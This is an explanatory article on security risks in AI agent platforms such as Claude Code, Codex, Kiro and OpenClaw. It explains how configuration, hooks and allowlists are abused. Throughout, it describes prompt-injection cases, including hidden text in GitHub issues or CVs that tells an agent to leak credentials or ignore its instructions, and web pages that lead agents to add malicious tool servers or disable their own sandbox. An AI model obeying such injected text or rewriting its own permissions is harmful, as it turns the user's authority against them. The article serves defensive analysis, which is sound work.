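# Security risks from abuse of trust, configuration and autonomy in agent platforms

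## Agent platforms and attacks that need no memory bug

An agent platform is software that connects an AI model to tools, files, credentials and services so that it can carry out tasks for a person. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agent platforms for programming, and OpenClaw is an open-source platform for more general work. Without tools, a model can only reply with text. A platform also lets it edit files, run programs and send messages, so a security failure can result in a deleted folder or a leaked key.

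Much of software security deals with memory bugs, such as buffer overflows, which let an attacker read or overwrite a program's memory. Many attacks on agent platforms don't need a memory bug. The tools that read files and run commands work as designed, and the harm comes from an attacker getting them to do so. Tracing a single request through the platform shows where an outsider can get in.

### One request, step by step

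*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent security, opens with an ordinary task. A developer gives OpenClaw access to a Python project and asks it to summarise recent GitHub issues (bug reports and requests that users post on a project's page) and update the documentation to match.

The platform first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex includes: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks a command can reach), any instructions from the user's settings, further instructions gathered from several files, the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role, such as "developer" or "user", which indicates how much weight the model should give it. Claude Code works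 similarly. According to Anthropic's glossary, it loads the project's instruction file at the start of every session, along with notes the model wrote in earlier sessions. Most of what the model reads therefore comes from somewhere other than the developer's request, and in a shared project, other people may have written part of it.

The model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, here one that fetches the issues. The request is text that names a tool and its arguments, and the platform determines how to handle it. The model has no direct access to GitHub or the disk.

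Claude Code then checks the proposed call against rules that deny it, allow it or refer it to the user. The permission mode decides any call the rules don't cover. In manual mode, the user approves file edits and shell commands. Recent versions instead start interactive sessions in a mode where a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, but Bolin notes that the sandbox doesn't cover third-party tools, which must enforce their own limits.

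Finally, the tool runs with the user's credentials. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can do anything the user could do from the command line. The platform adds the result to the context and queries the model again, and this loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a final message. Each new prompt normally contains the whole previous one, so the text of the GitHub issues stays in the context alongside the developer's request while the model makes its later decisions.

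In Chen and colleagues' scenario, one of those issues contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. Each step is an ordinary local action under the developer's authority, and the log shows plausible tool calls. The scenario is constructed, but Chen and colleagues count eight widely used coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which audits found exploitable weaknesses between April and September 2025.

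### Extensions and trust boundaries

Most people add extensions to their agent platform, such as MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. One server might search a company's chat archive, and another might fetch the weather. The server supplies a description of each tool, which the platform passes to the model. The MCP specification says that platforms must get the user's consent before any tool call and should distrust tool descriptions unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol cannot enforce either rule, so that responsibility lies with whoever builds the platform.

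A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. The model reads these instructions and may or may not follow them. A hook is a command that the platform runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session. It runs every time, regardless of the model's output, so an attacker who can write a hook into the settings does not need to persuade the model.

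Instruction files, skills, hooks, permissions and tool-server declarations make up the harness, the configuration around a model. (Anthropic and OpenAI also use the word for the whole program that runs the agent loop.) Much of the harness can sit in files inside the project folder, so anyone who can change the project can change that part of the harness. Claude Code therefore asks for workspace trust, the user's one-time confirmation that a folder is safe to open with the agent, and ignores some of the folder's settings until then.

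A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that are trusted to different degrees. The documentation job crosses at least four: strangers' text enters the context, the model's proposal enters the platform, the platform hands an approved call to a tool that another company may have written, and the tool presents the developer's credentials to a service. In Chen and colleagues' view, security depends both on the model behaving well and on the system limiting how far authority expands as it passes along this chain.

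### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. Hidden instructions in a GitHub issue are one example. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simpler one in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. An applicant with no access to that system uses a hidden line in their CV to tell the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may comply.

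Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) groups prompt injection with older attacks. In a buffer overflow, over-long data ends up running as computer commands. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form ends up as part of a database command. Both attacks confuse data with instructions, and prompt injection appears to do the same.

David C accepts the resemblance but argues that it misleads engineers. A database engine treats commands and data differently by design, so a developer can use a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance so that outside text cannot alter it. A language model has no such distinction. It predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. Developers can train models to favour the user's instructions, mark outside text as data or scan it for attacks. These measures make attacks less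 likely to succeed, but they don't create a boundary between commands and data. The same is true of the roles in Codex's prompt, which rank the messages for the model but do not isolate them from one another. David C thinks a complete fix may never come, and would rather have engineers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

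*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user a final answer with no trace of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

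The contestants saw the conversation in advance and knew which tool call they were aiming for, which real attackers often would not. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which date from late 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. But even a low success rate is a risk when attackers can easily try again. Successes in the contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

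### What counts as feature abuse

Prompt injection is one way to start an attack. Feature abuse is a wider category, covering attacks in which every function the attack depends on works as its developers designed it, and the harm comes from who can trigger those functions, under what settings, or with whose authority. Changing at least one of these three must have been enough to prevent the harm. Accidental harm is excluded because feature abuse requires an attacker.

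An attack is feature abuse if it would still work after every component had been fixed to match its documentation exactly.

| Kind of incident | What goes wrong | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bug | A program reads or writes memory that should be out of reach | Correct the code |
| Ordinary injection flaw | A program pastes outside data into a command, and part of the data runs | Keep data and command apart |
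| Stolen password | An attacker logs in as the user | Cancel the password, demand a second proof of identity |
| Unprompted mistake | The model chooses a harmful action with no attacker involved | Narrow what the agent can do, make actions reversible |
| Feature abuse | A working function serves the wrong person, under the wrong settings or with the wrong authority | Change who can trigger it, the settings or the authority behind it |

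Some of these categories are less distinct than the table suggests. An attacker who steals a password holds the credential and can use it anywhere, while an attacker who abuses a feature doesn't need to see the credential, because the platform uses it on their behalf. But feature abuse can lead to credential theft. In the GitHub scenario, the attacker abuses a file reader to get cloud credentials, and anything they then do with those credentials is credential theft.

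Mistakes are harder to separate from abuse, since the damage can be identical. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's false beliefs, which once led only to misinformation, lead to irreversible acts such as tampering with files or transferring money when the model has tools. An agent that deletes a folder may have misread its task, or it may have been attacked through a web page containing an instruction to delete the folder. The same limits on deletion would help in both cases, but an investigator who confuses them will search for a nonexistent attacker or miss a real one.

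The test also depends on what the developers promised. If a platform has a filter meant to block dangerous commands and one gets through, the attack exploits a defect, as in some of the OpenClaw advisories. If the platform never had such a filter, the same command is feature abuse.

The definition of feature abuse is hardest to apply to the model itself. The model is meant to act on instructions in text, and its developers know that it cannot reliably identify whose instructions they are, so there is no correct behaviour for a patch to restore. It seems more useful to treat this as a known property of the component than as a malfunction, much as David C recommends, and to ask why a stranger's text could reach a tool that carries the user's authority. Nobody designed the model to follow strangers' instructions, so one could call every successful prompt injection a malfunction, but then hardly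 any attack that goes through the model would count as feature abuse.

### Old abuse and what the model adds

Attacks that abuse a product's intended features are older than AI agents. Office macros are small programs stored inside a document, and Word and Excel could run them when the user opened the file. Companies used macros to automate forms, and attackers put malicious ones in documents they sent to strangers. Older versions of Windows could, without asking the user, start a program named in a file on an inserted disc or memory stick. Both features worked as designed, but the design wrongly trusted whoever supplied the document or disc to influence what the computer ran. Microsoft eventually changed the defaults. Windows stopped starting programs from memory sticks automatically, and Office now blocks macros in files from the internet unless the user unblocks them.

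Security catalogues have included such attacks for years. MITRE's *CAPEC-210*, a 2014 entry in a public list of attack patterns, covers the use of an application's existing functionality in ways its makers did not intend. It is broader than feature abuse as defined above because it also includes flooding a service with traffic. The pattern that MITRE (2014) calls functionality misuse, in which the attacker uses an unaltered function for an unintended purpose, is closer to that definition. There has never been a general fix for these weaknesses. OWASP's *Periodic Table of Vulnerabilities Abuse of Functionality*, a guide from a web security non-profit, treats them as specific to each application and recommends reviewing its features one at a time for ways an attacker could misuse each one.

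A model in the loop makes that exercise harder, because text can now trigger functions. A malicious macro had to be a program, and a mail filter could check whether a document contained one. An agent may act on a plain sentence in an email, a calendar entry or a bug report. Filtering for known bad phrases is a poor defence because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase the sentence endlessly. The model also chooses which function to use, so a sentence may lead to any tool in the session, whereas a disc could start only the program it named. David C advises assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. By that measure, adding a payment tool to an agent that reads mail makes reading mail riskier, even if the mail reader itself is unchanged.

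### Two mixed cases

Real attacks often combine an abused feature with an ordinary defect. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues, from the security company QAX and three universities, tested five open-source frameworks in which a model operates an Android phone from a PC. The PC takes a screenshot of the phone, the model picks the next tap or text to type, and the PC sends it to the phone through Android Debug Bridge, an interface meant for software developers. They assumed that the user had already installed a malicious app that lacked deep control of the system.

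Such an app can lay very faint text over the screen. At 2% opacity, which people can't see, all six models in the study read the text in at least 18 of 20 trials. The text was a harmless phrase, so these trials measured whether the models could read it, not whether they would obey it. In four of the frameworks, the software pasted the text the model entered into a command line on the PC without neutralising characters that have a special meaning there, so words on the phone's screen could become a command on the PC. The researchers used this to start a calculator program on the PC and succeeded in all 20 trials with each of the four. The attack failed on the fifth framework, Open-AutoGLM, which encodes the text before putting it into the command.

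By the test above, the takeover of the PC is a long-known kind of injection flaw, not feature abuse, because a function meant to type text ran part of it as a command. The standard repair is to pass the text as a separate argument that the command line never interprets. The new element is the route the text takes, through a screenshot that a model transcribes, and the repair doesn't close that route. Open-AutoGLM was safe from the command-line attack, but its model still read the hidden text and typed the user's login details into a fake screen displayed by the malicious app.

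In a purer case from the same study, three of the frameworks send some or all of the text they type as a broadcast, an Android message that any app can register to receive. The test app needed no permissions to collect this text and succeeded in all 20 trials with each framework. Android delivered the broadcasts as designed, but the frameworks' developers had chosen a public channel for private text. The fix is to restrict which apps can receive the broadcasts.

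According to Zhang and colleagues, the projects offered no confidential way to report a security problem, so the researchers used public contacts and third-party reporting services instead. Their paper records no fixes so far.

The other mixed case involves a memory bug. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reported in July 2026 that researchers at Accomplish AI had used a flaw in the Linux kernel to take control of the virtual machine in which Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, ran. This exposed the user's Mac because Cowork had shared the Mac's files with the virtual machine, with permission to change them. Each link in such a chain needs its own assessment and fix, because patching the bug does not remove the permission or the channel that made it so damaging.

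### Trust, configuration and autonomy

The links abused in these chains come from trust, configuration and autonomy. The platform misplaces trust when it gives someone's text or request more authority than that person should have. The phone frameworks, for example, assume that everything in a screenshot shows the device's true state. Configuration is a source when an outsider can write the settings, or when they leave open a tool, channel or folder that the job does not need. Examples are the Mac's shared files and a developers' debugging interface left on for everyday use. Autonomy is the freedom to act without a check by anyone or anything outside the model, so a bad instruction can take effect before a person has seen it.

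Suppose a small wholesaler has an agent that reads the supplier mailbox every night and files the invoices. Months ago, someone gave it a tool for editing supplier records so it could correct a batch of addresses, and nobody removed the tool afterwards. An attacker posing as a regular supplier emails an invoice with a note saying the company has changed banks. The agent files the invoice and updates the supplier's account number, and the payment system later pays the new account.

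The mail reader, the records tool and the payment system all worked. The agent took a stranger's note as an instruction (trust), it still had a tool it didn't need for filing invoices (configuration), and it changed the supplier's account number at night with nobody to confirm it (autonomy). If the wholesaler had removed the old tool, or a clerk had phoned the supplier before the new account number took effect, the email would have done little harm.

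## Configuration files that start programs and grant permissions

The wholesaler's own staff had left the supplier-records tool switched on. In many attacks on coding agents, an outsider supplies the dangerous setting, either by putting it in a project's files or by planting hostile text that leads the agent to write it.

The settings that matter most here are executable configuration, which means any setting that determines which program runs or which action needs no approval. Examples include the command that starts a tool server and a rule that lets the agent run shell commands without asking. A colour theme or a tab width is a passive setting, because a hostile value might annoy the user but can't start a program or remove an approval step.

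Executable configuration also differs from source code because it can start a program that the user never chose to run. This may happen when a developer opens a downloaded project just to look at it. A developer who runs the project's tests has chosen to execute a stranger's code, and can read it first or use a spare machine.

Permission settings can grant more than the user intends. Kiro, a programming environment from Amazon Web Services (AWS) with a built-in agent, lets users list trusted commands that need no approval. According to its documentation, Kiro checks only whether a command begins with a trusted pattern, so the unchecked remainder could include a second command chained to the first.

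### What a harness contains

*Scanning the Harness*, a Red Hat study of public projects by Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), divides the harness into the parts below. Platforms load these parts differently, even when the file formats look the same. The timings are for Claude Code unless the table names Kiro.

| Part | What it holds | When it takes effect | Can it start a program or remove an approval? |
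|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Standing instructions for the model | Start of a session | Only if the model acts on it |
| Skill | Instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts | When the user or the model invokes it | Yes, if it pre-approves tools |
| Hook | A command | At its set event | Yes |
| Tool-server declaration | The command that starts an MCP server | Start of a session; in Kiro, also when the file changes | Yes |
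| Permission rule | A tool or command to allow, deny or refer to the user | At each tool call | Yes, if it allows |
| Subagent file | A description of a helper agent | When the main agent delegates a task | Depends on the platform |

Like hooks, tool servers can start before the model has read anything. Permission rules take effect later and can limit one another. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require the user's approval, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A skill's pre-approval is narrower because it lasts only until the user's next message and deny rules still apply.

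### Settings that arrive with a project

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file inside the project, so that a team can share them. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three ways an attacker who controls that file could exploit it. They work for Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, but Anthropic fixed all three problems before they published.

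The first problem, reported in July 2025, involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically. When a user opened a project, a dialog asked whether to trust it and mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Claude Code asked before the model ran a shell command, so a user could reasonably expect it to ask before running a hook too. But once the user accepted the dialog, a hook in the project's settings ran without further confirmation. This was feature abuse because hooks worked as designed, but a stranger could choose the command. Anthropic fixed the problem by making the warning clearer.

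The second problem, CVE-2025-59536, bypassed the improved warning. A project can declare MCP servers, and Claude Code starts each one by running a command from the declaration. Two other settings approve those servers automatically so that teams don't have to set them up by hand, but the project's own files could turn these settings on. In the researchers' test, the command ran before the user could read the trust dialog. The automatic approval worked as designed, but it took effect before the check that was supposed to control it. Anthropic changed the order so that no server starts before the user agrees.

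In the third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, a project could change the address where Claude Code sends its model requests. Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the trust dialog, and each request included the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying account. The setting is not executable configuration by the definition above, because an address neither starts a program nor removes an approval. A reviewer who looked only for commands would therefore miss it. The stolen key could do wider damage than code on one laptop, because it could give the attacker access to files that the victim's whole team shared through Anthropic's service. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before making any network request. TechRadar reported severity scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the tool-server flaw and 5.3 for the key leak.

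Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, can also run commands from its configuration. It keeps a project's local settings in a hidden folder called .git. One setting, core.fsmonitor, holds a command that Git runs to find changed files faster. Coding agents often call Git in the background to check the current branch and what has changed. If an attacker wrote the setting, these checks run the attacker's command.

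In September 2026, the security company Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws of this kind in seven command-line coding agents. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the command ran with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code before the user had logged in. The developers of goose, Claude Code and Cursor had shipped fixes. But Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and a second path in Claude Code still ran the command when Manifold retested on September 1, and these four flaws remained unpatched at publication.

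The attack does not involve the model. In goose, an open-source agent, the command ran before the program had contacted a model, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-72718*.

These flaws are harder to exploit than the ones in Claude Code's project settings because cloning a project from a site such as GitHub copies the Claude Code settings file but not the local Git settings. The attacker has to deliver the project as a folder that already contains .git, for example in a zip archive or on a shared drive. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* points out that colleagues and consultants commonly exchange files this way.

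The fault could lie with Git or with the program that runs it. *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, an advisory from 2022, recounts an early view that such settings are "features, not bugs", and that the vulnerable component is the tool that runs Git on an untrusted project. This view seems right for coding agents, because Git can't check whether the user trusts a folder, while the platform can check whether it has asked. Manifold advises developers to override dangerous Git settings whenever their tools run Git in the background.

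Blocking core.fsmonitor alone would not be enough, because other Git settings can also start a program. OpenAI's disclosures for Codex, as republished by vulnerability databases, involve the file-monitoring command in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), a file filter in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) and the location of Git's hooks in OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590*. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI credited three unrelated research groups for its disclosures, which suggests that the weakness is not hard to find.

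Most of this evidence comes from researchers' tests, but attackers have used such files too. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm that set seven configuration files to run the same malicious program, some for Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor and others for ordinary package managers. SafeDep sells tools to defend against such attacks.

### Agents that rewrite their own settings

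An attacker who can't put a configuration file in the project may be able to use prompt injection to get the agent to write one, if the platform lets the agent edit its own executable configuration.

In 2025, an attacker could use hostile text to make Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, change its own settings file. Amp would either add commands to the list of those that needed no approval or declare a server that the attacker controlled. Either edit let the attacker run code on the developer's machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, includes this among eleven attacks on real products.

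The paper compares this to privilege escalation, in which a program with limited rights gains greater ones. Every security design has a trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for its protections to hold. This base includes the permission settings but not the model, because outsiders can influence the model's output. Amp allowed the model to edit those settings, so the model could change its own restrictions.

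Kiro had the same problem at its release in July 2025. *AWS Kiro*, an article on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes how hostile text could lead the agent to put arbitrary commands on the approved list or add a malicious MCP server. AWS released a fix that August.

The flaw, or one very like it, was present again in February 2026. Fishbein (2026), in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, reports joint work by the security companies Intezer and Kodem Security. The attack went as follows:

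1. The user asked Kiro to fetch a web page and approved the fetch.
2. The page contained hidden instructions to add a tool server.
3. The agent wrote the new server into a settings file in the user's home folder, without asking for approval.
4. Kiro noticed that the file had changed, reloaded it and ran the command it contained.

In some cases, Kiro showed a pop-up about the changed configuration, but it reloaded the file whatever the user answered. Either the 2025 fix had not covered the copy of the file in the home folder, or a later version had undone the fix.

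The attack worked within one or two attempts on the versions the researchers tried. However, in the published demonstration, the user asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions. Fishbein argues that asking Kiro only to summarise a page would also be enough, but the attack might well fail more often that way.

CVE-2026-10591 belongs to a separate report, though some accounts use it for the tool-server attack Fishbein describes. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) covers Kiro's file-writing tool, which could write to places where a file's contents run automatically, such as a task file that takes effect when someone opens the folder. AWS credits the security company Cymulate. Both problems come from the same missing restriction on where the agent can write, and AWS fixed both in version 0.11. Fishbein says Amazon decided not to issue a CVE for the tool-server attack, so a company that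 tracks its exposure only by CVE number would have no entry for it.

### Protected paths

AWS fixed this by protecting the paths of certain files and folders. According to Kiro's documentation, the agent needs explicit approval before it writes to a protected path, even in the mode that otherwise lets it edit files freely. Approval has to come before the write because, if Kiro reloads a tool-server file as soon as it changes, undoing the edit doesn't undo what the program started by that file has already done.

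Kiro now has some stricter permission rules that users cannot override. The agent can never write to the folders that hold its own settings, and it must ask before it changes a project's .git folder, hooks or agent definitions. The absolute ban seems better for permission files, because a user in the middle of a task may approve a prompt without understanding what the change will do. Users can still change those permissions by editing the file by hand.

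The list of protected paths has to be complete, which is hard because it must include files belonging to other programs. The task file in AWS's bulletin, for example, follows the format of Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor. Any program that reads settings from the project may require another path on the list.

The restriction must also cover every way of writing a file. In Codex, text in a hostile project could lead the agent to run, without approval, a Git command that writes files. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591*, that command could change Codex's configuration, and Codex could start the attacker's MCP server the next time it loaded the file. A rule that applied only to the agent's file-editing tool would not have stopped this write. Codex's filesystem sandbox could still block it on macOS and Linux, because the sandbox applies to every command.

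The sandbox setting needs the same protection. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports a case where an attacker's text could lead agents to turn off the sandbox.

### What workspace trust covers

Workspace trust is supposed to keep a project's executable configuration from running until the user agrees, but on some platforms agreeing also removes a check on the agent. In Kiro, for example, trusted folders default to a mode in which the agent edits files without asking.

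The check fails if anything runs before the user answers, as in the Claude Code and Git flaws. Code editors had the same problem years earlier. The Hacker News reports that the security company Sonar found similar bypasses of the trust dialog in 2021 versions of Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors. In 2026 the Zed editor still had a variant. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-44465*, a malicious Git setting could run a command even when the user had opened the folder in untrusted mode.

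Later changes can also undo a fix. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from checking Git status before the user accepted the trust dialog. Manifold found the same behaviour in a version from June 2026, and Anthropic fixed it again. New features often need information about the project at startup, so a developer can easily reintroduce an early call to Git without thinking of it as a security change.

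Even with the order right, the user's decision applies to a folder whose contents will change. Suppose a developer trusts a company project in January. In March, an attacker takes over a colleague's account and adds a hook as part of a large, otherwise useful update. If the platform relies on the January decision, the hook runs at the start of the developer's next session after downloading the update. Donenfeld and Vanunu warn about such malicious contributions and note that reviewers tend to see settings files as information about a project and check them less carefully than its code.

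In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI published an attack called TrustFall. Kwon, who has built a tool to address the problem, writes in *The real attack surface for AI coding agents is the config file* that a user who cloned and opened a malicious project was one click away from running the attacker's code in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI or GitHub Copilot. That click is weak evidence that the user had examined the project's settings, whether or not it makes them responsible for the result.

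A platform could do better by recording the executable settings the user saw at the time of approval, then showing the difference and asking again when one changes. It could also ignore the most dangerous settings when they come from project files. Kapner and colleagues note that Claude Code has done this since version 2.1.257 with the setting for the mode that skips permission checks.

Neither measure would catch every change. A tool-server declaration can name a software package without specifying a version. The platform may then run new code even though the project has not changed since the user approved it.

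### How common risky settings are

*Scanning the Harness* measured how often public projects contain such open-ended declarations. Kapner and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that advertise or distribute agent configuration, using topic labels, mentions of configuration files in project descriptions, thirty curated lists and plugin marketplaces, and found 9,295 candidates. They removed 3,065 with no harness parts, 1,633 with only instruction files, and 1,322 with a single type of part and fewer than five skills. After they removed duplicates, failed downloads and a few others, 3,171 remained.

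Of these, 2,660 were setups, which combine at least two types of harness part. The other 511 were collections of five or more skills, with no other parts except perhaps an instruction file. The team used its own scanner to check each project for three kinds of security exposure.

| Exposure | Setups (2,660) | Skill collections (511) |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server package with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | 0 |
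| Settings that allow a broad range of commands | 67 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Skill that pre-approves a broad range of tools | 101 (3.8%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| At least one of these | 409 (15.4%) | 19 (3.7%) |

Skill collections score zero because, by definition, they contain no server declarations or permission settings for the scanner to find, so the zeros don't show that they are safer. Similarly, the 9.8% figure understates how often people leave versions open, because most setups declare no MCP server. Among the 1,063 setups that have MCP configuration, 24.5% include a package with no fixed version. The usual fix is to specify the version, though the package may load others whose versions also need to be specified.

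The scanner also checked for three formatting problems, such as a missing description, which can stop a component from working on some platforms but are not security exposures. Including these raises the total to 475 setups, or 17.9%.

To check the scanner, the team wrote a second program that applied the same rules independently. The two programs agreed on nearly every finding, but both wrongly counted a rule allowing "find" with any arguments as permission to run anything. They did so because "find", a command that searches for files, can also run another program on each file it finds. According to Claude Code's documentation, however, such a rule does not automatically approve the forms of "find" that run programs or delete files. Correcting this mistake removed 62 findings and reduced the total for all six categories from 503 setups to 488.

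The second program could catch errors in the code but not in the team's understanding of the platform, because both programs relied on that understanding. Kapner and colleagues recommend testing scanners against the documented exceptions of each platform version. They have not tested all the remaining permission patterns this way, so there may be other errors of the same kind.

The drop from 488 setups to 475 came from judgements about context, such as whether a file was only a template. A language model judged the disputed cases, and one of the researchers reviewed its decisions. The model and the researcher agreed on only 70.7% of these cases, not much better than chance given how often each answer occurred. This hardly affects the result, since the total would be between 474 and 488 however the disputed cases were decided.

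A larger uncertainty is what the settings do in practice. To show harm, a study would have to establish that a setting exists, that the platform interprets it in a dangerous way, and that someone runs it in conditions an attacker can exploit. Kapner and colleagues measured whether the settings exist and used documentation to assess how platforms interpret them, but did not test whether anyone runs them in exploitable conditions. They did not know whether users had trusted the folders, what credentials the agents had, or whether a sandbox or company policy limited the commands. A broad permission may be sensible on a disposable machine that holds no secrets.

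In an exploratory check, the team searched for links between parts that read credentials and parts that use the network. None of the six alerts was an attack. Five were ordinary uses of a key with the service that had issued it, and in the sixth, the scanner had misclassified code that counts tokens as code that reads credentials.

The 15.4% is also not an estimate for all agent users, because the sample over-represents projects that publicise their configuration, counts a popular project the same as an abandoned one, and leaves out private company setups. The scan could have missed dangerous projects too, because its rules omit some build tools that can run code and none of its six categories covers what a hook does. A scan of GitHub projects could not have found the local Git settings that Manifold reported, because cloning does not copy them.

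## Identity checks and command filters in OpenClaw

Coding agents usually take instructions from the person at the keyboard, but OpenClaw takes them through chat apps, so it has to check who sent each message. Some owners also restrict which commands the agent may run. Researchers have found many ways to bypass both the identity checks and the command restrictions.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a weekend project for controlling a computer by text message. It took its current name in late January 2026. By March 3 it had more stars (users' bookmarks) than any other software project on GitHub, according to *ASTELD*, a scheme for classifying agent platforms (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026).

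An order passes through four parts of OpenClaw. A channel adapter connects OpenClaw to one messaging service, such as Telegram, and checks the sender against an allowlist, the owner's list of people who may use the agent. The gateway, a server that normally runs on the owner's machine, authenticates the other parts and passes requests between them. The agent runtime sends the text to a model and receives the tool calls the model proposes. A node then runs the commands on the same machine or on another that the owner has paired with the gateway. The node can check each command against a second allowlist, which contains approved commands.

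### The 470 advisories

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw from January 31 to April 15, 2026, by the part of the platform where the vulnerable operation took place. It also gives counts for an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories from February.

| Part of the platform | What it controls | February (190) | April (470) |
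|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections, credentials and roles | 40 | 121 |
| Messaging channels | Who can send the agent messages | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | Which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | How tool calls reach files, browsers and commands | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary | What sandboxed tools can reach | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | What third parties can add | 7 | 28 |
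| Context window | What text the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Three other parts | The operating system, the model provider and messages between agents | 0 | 6 |

The gateway and the channels together account for just over half of the April total. The gateway also had the most serious findings, with 7 rated Critical and 47 rated High.

Many of the study's case analyses still use the February snapshot. For example, Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 13 of the 35 channel advisories in February to changeable names, but they give no matching figure for the 119 in April.

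The totals also depend on how hard people looked, so a less popular platform with ten advisories could easily be less safe than OpenClaw. OpenClaw was a few months old and famous, and a single coordinated audit produced its first 73 advisories. Li and colleagues note that a burst of disclosures in March may reflect this scrutiny as much as any failure of governance. The count kept rising after the study ended, and by May 15 the project had published 602 advisories, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026).

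The low count of eleven advisories for the context window doesn't show that prompt injection is rare, because the project's own rules affect the count. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the maintainers normally close a prompt injection report without action unless the injection also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox.

Advisories also tend to miss mistakes owners make when setting up the platform. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) draws on Reddit discussions and GitHub issues instead, partly to capture these misconfigurations. The advisories are more useful for showing which design mistakes recur and how developers fixed them.

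### Names that anyone can change

Most messaging services assign each person a permanent account identifier, often a number, and let them choose a display name. Only the permanent identifier is safe to use in an allowlist.

OpenClaw's adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, compared entries in the owner's list of allowed users with the sender's display name as well as their permanent identifier. If an owner allowed the account with the identifier "alice", any other user on the service could, without special privileges, change their display name to "alice" and start giving the agent orders.

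On Telegram, the problem can begin without an attacker. A Telegram account has a permanent number and, optionally, a username that its holder can give up. If an owner gave a friend access to the agent by username and the friend later gave up that username, the next person to claim it would have inherited the friend's access.

Suwansathit and colleagues found the same mistake in adapters for Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage, among others. Each developer had worked independently, using one service's documentation, and OpenClaw had no shared code for establishing identity. Names were also convenient, since an owner is more likely to know a friend's username than a long account number. The researchers argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 advisories. Someone would still have had to choose the right field for each service, but reviewers could have looked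 for mistakes in one place.

For Telegram, the developers had tested name matching and confirmed that it worked. One automated test sent a group message from a person listed by username on the allowlist and checked that the agent received it. The fix kept the test but reversed it, changing the title to describe such messages as blocked and the expected number getting through from one to zero.

Before this change, an attack through a reclaimed username was therefore feature abuse. If such an attack worked today, it would exploit a defect. The test suite could not have revealed the problem because it checked only that the feature worked as intended.

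Removing name matching would have locked out people whom owners had allowed by username, so the developers added a repair tool that looks up each username and replaces it with the account number. The tool can find only the current holder of a username. If a stranger had already claimed an abandoned username, the repair would make the stranger's access permanent. Owners therefore needed to check the results.

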